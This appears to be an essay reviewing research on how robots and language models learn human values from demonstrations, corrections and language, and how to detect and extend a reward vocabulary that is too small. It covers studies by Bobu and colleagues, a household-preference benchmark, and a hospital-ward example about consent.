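Temperature meets both conditions. You can find the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable portion of it, and once you know the temperature, the details of one portion give you no further information about another. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, because a quantum model that predicts the gas equally well still determines the temperature, even if quantum physics removes atoms from the basic description of the world.

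This theorem doesn't guarantee that a machine will learn the concept of consent, although it might, because some parts of a scene don't show whether a person consented. For example, a recording of a patient swallowing a pill doesn't show whether she agreed to take it.

Evidence also suggests that language models learn human concepts from text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that models trained only to predict text develop concepts whose structure predicts human judgements and resembles patterns of brain activity. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found that both brains and models represent meaning in a way that is partly independent of which language is used.

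Moral concepts show a similar pattern. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models and found a direction in the models' internal activity for each of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). These directions separated Reddit posts much as human labels did, and pushing a model's activity along one of them changed its moral judgements predictably. The researchers also found narrower features with recognisable meanings. A designer who wrote a reward function in terms of such features could check what it depends on, which is much harder with raw internal activity.

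Concepts from language can also capture more than a list of measurements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that judging whether an action was helpful involves working out what the person being helped was trying to do, then whether the action helped them do it. They suggest taking approximate meanings from language models and building them into more structured models of how people decide.

Shared concepts might also help with features that designers forget. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which always have gaps. People working under a contract take into account which actions their community considers wrong, and the paper argues that machines will need to do the same.

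### How far models share human concepts

A model may recognise a concept when asked about it but fail to use it unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models on abstract words in two ways. In an open-ended test, the models listed properties for each word, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories such as social content and emotion. In the other test, the models rated words on named dimensions, including emotion and morality.

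| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties freely | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Rating words on named dimensions | 0.76 | 0.87 |

When listing freely, the models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions and inner states. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at listing. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, so a designer who used one model to check another could miss errors they share.

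These results suggest that a designer should name the features that matter and have a model score outcomes on them, instead of leaving the choice of features to the model. But this works only for features the designer has thought of.

The gaps also seem largest in the concepts most relevant to values. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five models rate 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions. They then tested how well the ratings explained the match between a storyteller's brain activity and that of 22 listeners. Larger models came closer to people, but the biggest differences were in animacy, emotion and socialness. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, so later models may have narrowed the gap.

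It is less clear whether models organise moral concepts as people do. Moral psychologists divide moral concerns into those that protect individuals and those that bind groups together. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found no sign of this division in small open models. But the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.10, because there are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three. People also differ among themselves. According to *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a model's moral judgements vary with the language of the question and only partly match native speakers' values.

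### Situations no human has faced

All this evidence concerns words and situations that people already know. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) found that familiar concepts produced coherent internal representations in image-recognition networks, while unfamiliar or altered ones did not. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is of little help in new situations, because it assumes that both observers already make the same predictions, and a machine in a new situation may predict events that people don't expect.

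Human concepts can also break down when features that used to occur together no longer do. Before mechanical ventilators, loss of heartbeat and loss of brain function each soon led to the other. Either sign was enough to tell whether someone had died, so the concept of death nearly met the condition that a concept be computable from either part alone. With a ventilator, a heart can keep beating after the brain has permanently stopped working, so the two signs no longer always match.

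The way people had treated the dying until then gave no evidence of which sign of death mattered when a patient's heart still beat but the brain had stopped working, just as nurses' past choices provide little evidence about a treatment none has used. A learner with one feature called "dead" would have had to guess whether it applied to these patients. With separate features for heart and brain, it could have described the new case, but it would still have had no evidence of how to weigh them. Doctors, families and lawmakers had to work out what they valued, and some still disagree.

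## Noticing that a vocabulary is too small, and extending it

A learner with too few features can be completely confident in the wrong values, because it picks the best reward function it can express without checking whether that function is good enough. To do better, it needs a way to detect that none of the functions it can express fits, and then a way to add the missing features.

### Impossible and inefficient choices

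The clearest sign that a vocabulary is too small is a choice the learner had ruled out. If the household robot assumes that its owner can carry the cup by four routes and she takes a fifth, its list of her options is incomplete. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default policy. Designers have to choose that default carefully, because stopping is safe when a robot is carrying a cup but dangerous when it is supporting a patient. This sign becomes rarer as the list of options grows. A robot that assumes its owner could take any route will never see her take one it had ruled out, only ones it had considered unlikely.

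Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, found a way to use improbable behaviour. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup past a woman, and she pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it does have one for distance from the table, and the push also brings the arm a little closer to the table. An ordinary learner concludes that she wants the cup nearer the table.

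Someone who wanted that would have pushed straight down. The robot therefore calculates u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by as much as her actual push u did, and estimates

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions a push has. This is the β of the Boltzmann-rational model, here measuring how efficiently she pursued the objectives the robot knows about. For a simple case with two dimensions, suppose she pushes sideways with a force of 10 and down with a force of 1. A downward push of 1 would have lowered the arm just as much, so β̂ = 2/(2 × (101 − 1)) = 0.01. If she pushes down with a force of 5 and sideways with a force of 1, β̂ = 2/(2 × (26 − 25)) = 1.

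The robot then turns β̂ into a probability that the correction concerns something it knows about. To make this possible, the researchers recorded corrections of both kinds and measured how often each value of β̂ occurred. If a value is nine times as common among irrelevant corrections, a robot that starts with even odds gives this one a 10 percent chance of being relevant. The usual learning rule is

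new weights = old weights − α · (Φ(corrected route) − Φ(planned route)),

where Φ adds up the features along a route, the weights are costs and α sets the size of the step. Bobu and colleagues multiply the step by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with the probability of relevance. A correction that is certainly irrelevant changes nothing.

In the first study, 12 people each pushed a real robot arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. β̂ was close to zero when the robot lacked the feature in question and significantly higher when it had it. Twelve participants then corrected a robot that was learning as it moved. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two, and in one task of each pair it lacked the relevant feature. The new method brought the robot's movements significantly closer to the desired ones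 than the ordinary rule did when the feature was missing, and did equally well when it was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies the same idea to full demonstrations.

The method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, so the arm will pass too close to the woman again next time. A low β̂ can also have causes other than a missing feature. A user who can't steer well with a joystick would look as if she were pursuing an unknown objective, even if the robot had every feature she cared about.

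### Gaps that cause no surprise

Neither warning sign appears when the vocabulary gives different actions the same name. If the ward's log records both ways of giving a pill as "give pill", none of the nurses' recorded choices looks impossible or inefficient, because the log omits the detail that would have looked odd.

A missing feature can be just as hard to notice if a listed one varies with it. In the previous section's example, the learner wrongly concluded that nurses asked patients questions because they liked slowness, yet it predicted their behaviour exactly. The error would show up only if the length of the conversations varied. If asking took four minutes instead of two, nurses with the same true values would ask 73 percent of the time, but the learner would predict 94 percent. A designer who suspects a missing feature could look for situations in which the listed features vary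 independently of whatever else might matter.

A feature can also be on the list and still go unlearned. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at all sorts of distances, although she does care about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own β:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

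where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along trajectory τ, θᵢ is how much she values it and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ. If it is close to zero, she may be indifferent to the laptop or may just have been busy with the cup.

Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with simulations in which a policy either pursued or ignored that feature, and picks out the features the demonstrator probably didn't attend to. It then requests more demonstrations with a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". In simulation and with a real robot arm, these requests recovered the reward significantly better than random requests or just collecting more data. But the robot can ask only about features it already has.

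### Teaching a missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) added the step that the 2018 method lacked. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot stops adjusting its weights and asks the person for feature traces, the partial movements described in the first section. Each trace starts where the feature is strongest and ends where it is weakest.

A neural network learns the feature from comparisons between the states on each trace. Training applies the Boltzmann formula to every pair of states on a trace, with the amount of the feature in place of the reward, and pushes the network to give the earlier state the higher value. A trace of 39 states, the average in one of the experiments, contains 741 such pairs, so a few traces are enough. Training also pushes all the starting points toward the same value, and likewise all the end points. The robot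 then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the correction it couldn't explain to set the weight.

Rewards learned this way from up to ten expert traces were closer to the truth than rewards learned from the same number of full demonstrations. Twelve other people then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones, and still led to better rewards than an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot. This is probably partly because a trace only has to show what matters, whereas a demonstration also has to show how to trade it off against everything else.

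All twelve participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study therefore doesn't show whether people can work out for themselves which features the robot is missing. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

Another limit is that feature traces can add only features that the robot's sensors can detect. The network computes each new feature from the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it, or from the orientation of its hand. None of these inputs depends on whether a patient agreed to take a pill, so no movement of the arm could teach the network that feature.

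### Asking what changed

Words can convey features that are hard to demonstrate, and *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses a change in behaviour as the cue to look for them. In one example, a user shows a robot how to throw away a can, walking straight to the bin when there is a shirt on the floor but taking a detour when there is a drill. The instruction to throw away the can mentions neither object. When two demonstrations differ by more than a set amount and the instruction doesn't explain why, GPT-4 proposes preferences that would explain the difference and assigns each a probability. If no proposal stands out, the robot asks the user. GPT-4 then selects the objects in the scene that matter, and the robot learns from an image with everything else blanked out.

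In nine simulated scenarios, this tended to work better than using the instruction alone, though the advantage was statistically significant in only four. For personal preferences, such as a favourite food, asking the user led to more successes than relying on the model's guess. Twelve participants found stating a preference less effortful and less frustrating than picking the relevant features from a list. A real four-legged robot that had seen someone avoid a drill also avoided a laptop, which it had never seen in training. The description "avoid electronics" covers both objects, which a record of the detour around the drill would not.

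People can also give reasons along with their comparisons. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), Peng, Sun and colleagues had participants choose the tastier of two mushrooms and name the features behind the choice. The learner assumes that the features they didn't mention are irrelevant, so it swaps different combinations of those features between the two mushrooms and adds each new pair to its data with the same winner. With six features and one reason, a single answer can produce 31 extra comparisons. In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, this learner needed fewer questions to learn accurate rewards than one trained on plain comparisons, especially when few features mattered. Giving reasons took people no longer than making plain comparisons, but comparing the mushrooms feature by feature took more time.

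The assumption about silence would be dangerous on a hospital ward. A reviewer might prefer a quick nurse who asked for the patient's consent to a slow one who didn't, and explain only that relief came sooner. After the swap, the data contain a preference for a quick nurse who didn't ask over a slow one who did. If the reviewer left out consent because she thought it too obvious to mention, the learner now has evidence against a value she holds, based on a preference she never expressed.

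### The benchmark of 290 preferences

People also leave much unsaid in everyday instructions. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark of 290 preferences about household tasks. A model sees three demonstrations in simulated rooms and then receives a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new scene. It must infer which of the user's habits applies and plan accordingly. The main tests cover 135 preferences about how to handle things or where to put them, and 80 about the order of tasks.

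The table shows how often two of the models named the right preference. GPT-5.5 received written logs of the demonstrations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received videos. Newer models have replaced both, so current accuracy may be higher.

| Type of preference | GPT-5.5, logs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, video |
|---|---|---|
| Handling and placement | 92% | 63% |
| The same, without demonstrations | 82% | 32% |
| Order of tasks | 78% | 52% |
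| The same, without demonstrations | 19% | 14% |

The second row shows that GPT-5.5 could often guess where people keep things without any evidence about this user, so a high score there is weak evidence that the model learned from behaviour. The order in which someone does things is much harder to guess, and the demonstrations made a large difference.

Xu and colleagues also counted how many actions they would have to add, delete or replace to turn each plan into the correct one. On handling and placement, GPT-5.5 needed 6.1 changes when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 2.4 when it first stated the preference in words and 0.1 when it was given the right preference. Plans averaged about 16 actions. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding the preference rather than acting on it. For the order of tasks, it needed 21.9, 12.5 and 9.8 changes, so planning remained hard even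 with the preference supplied.

Putting a preference into words also seems to help it carry over to new rooms. When the test moved from the demonstration room to a different one, Gemini's accuracy on task order fell from 68 to 52 percent, while GPT-5.5's fell from 87 to 78. Xu and colleagues explain that a rule such as "wash fruit before cutting it" keeps the person's intention and drops the layout of the kitchen. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stating a rule, because GPT-5.5 is a different model and also had perfect written descriptions of what happened. In a separate test, most of Gemini's improvement came from a prompt to consider the user's preference, and writing the preference down added a smaller gain.

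The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can notice that its vocabulary is too small. Its prompts list all the possible preferences, and the model has to choose from them. The results therefore measure how well models recognise a preference that somebody has already described.

### What language adds and what it leaves out

A user can describe in words a feature that no designer thought of, but the system still has to connect those words to something it can detect. In the study of drills and laptops, the language model chose from objects that a captioning program had described, and most failures on the real robot came from bad captions.

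In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) let people respond to a robot's movement in their own words, such as by telling it to stay farther from the stove. Ten participants rated the results 23.9 percent higher on average than those from ordinary comparisons. The researchers first trained the system to link sentences to movements, using pairs of recordings and sentences describing how the two recordings differed. For the real robot, those sentences covered speed, distance from a pan and success at picking up a spoon. A user can type anything, but the system would probably treat a comment about noise as a comment about one of those three.

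Words can also be too vague. *Masked IRL* (2025) gives the example of "Stay away", which doesn't specify whether a robot should avoid the laptop, the table or the person, and uses demonstrations to resolve the ambiguity. Like action labels, words can merge different actions. "Asked the patient" describes both a nurse who waits for an answer and one who questions a patient too sedated to reply.

Language therefore widens the vocabulary a great deal but does not remove the limit. Its main advantage may be that people can inspect and correct it. A user who reads "this person prefers slow nurses" can object at once, which is much harder to do with a list of numerical weights.

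### Many values, few actions

These results suggest designing a system that can describe outcomes in as many features as people can name, teach or demonstrate, but can act only in ways that people have approved. The wider outcome vocabulary makes the learner less likely to mistake one value for another, and restricting the action vocabulary limits the harm from values that are still missing. No study described here tested that combination, so its benefits are inferred from results about its parts.

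The design would sometimes produce a system that understands a preference and cannot act on it. The benchmark's 17 basic actions, for instance, include waiting but not asking a question. In this invented example, pain relief is worth 2, treating a patient without consent costs 3, and a robot on the ward has no way to ask:

| Action | Value if consent is not a feature | Value if it is | Can the robot do it? |
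|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then give the pill | 2 | 2 | No |
| Give the pill without asking | 2 | −1 | Yes |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | Yes |

With the consent feature, the robot waits instead of giving the pill, so a patient who would have said yes stays in pain. That is a drawback even if waiting is the better of the two available actions.

The robot could at least report the problem. The best action it can describe is worth 2 and the best it can take is worth 0, and the difference estimates what adding the missing action would be worth. The robot can only calculate this if it can evaluate actions it cannot take, which is one reason to keep the list of actions it can describe separate from the list it can take. However, errors in the reward function would also produce differences. For example, a robot that overvalued speed would overestimate the value of adding shortcuts. People should therefore decide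 which actions to add, and treat the robot's estimate only as a reason to investigate.

A wide outcome vocabulary also needs more data. In the bound by Zhu and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, other things being equal, so thirty features need about ten times as many comparisons as three. Extra features also create more chance correlations. Bobu and colleagues had this problem when they taught features from positions and orientations together, so they used one or the other.

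Questions add another difficulty because asking is itself an action. A robot that can say anything to learn about values no longer has a narrow action vocabulary, since it could also use words to mislead or pressure people. Merker and colleagues' robot avoids most of this problem by inserting the name of a feature into a fixed sentence. A chatbot can't be restricted this way because its whole job is to produce text. For language models, a narrow action vocabulary would have to mean limits on which responses are likely or which tools the model can use, rather than a short list of tokens.

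Sometimes the action vocabulary has to grow. The robot on the ward needs a way to ask, and a robot whose skills each last ten steps needs a way to stop partway through one when a child runs in front of it. New treatments and emergencies will require actions that the original recordings don't contain.

Adding an action to the vocabulary is not enough if the system also limits its choices according to how often humans take each action. A quantilizer never takes an action with a base probability of zero, so designers have to choose a probability for the new action. They cannot estimate it from past behaviour, although supervised trials could help them revise it.

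New actions can also have effects that the old features don't cover. A nasal spray might cause nosebleeds, which the ward's pills never caused. Designers would need to add bleeding to the outcome vocabulary before letting the robot use the spray.
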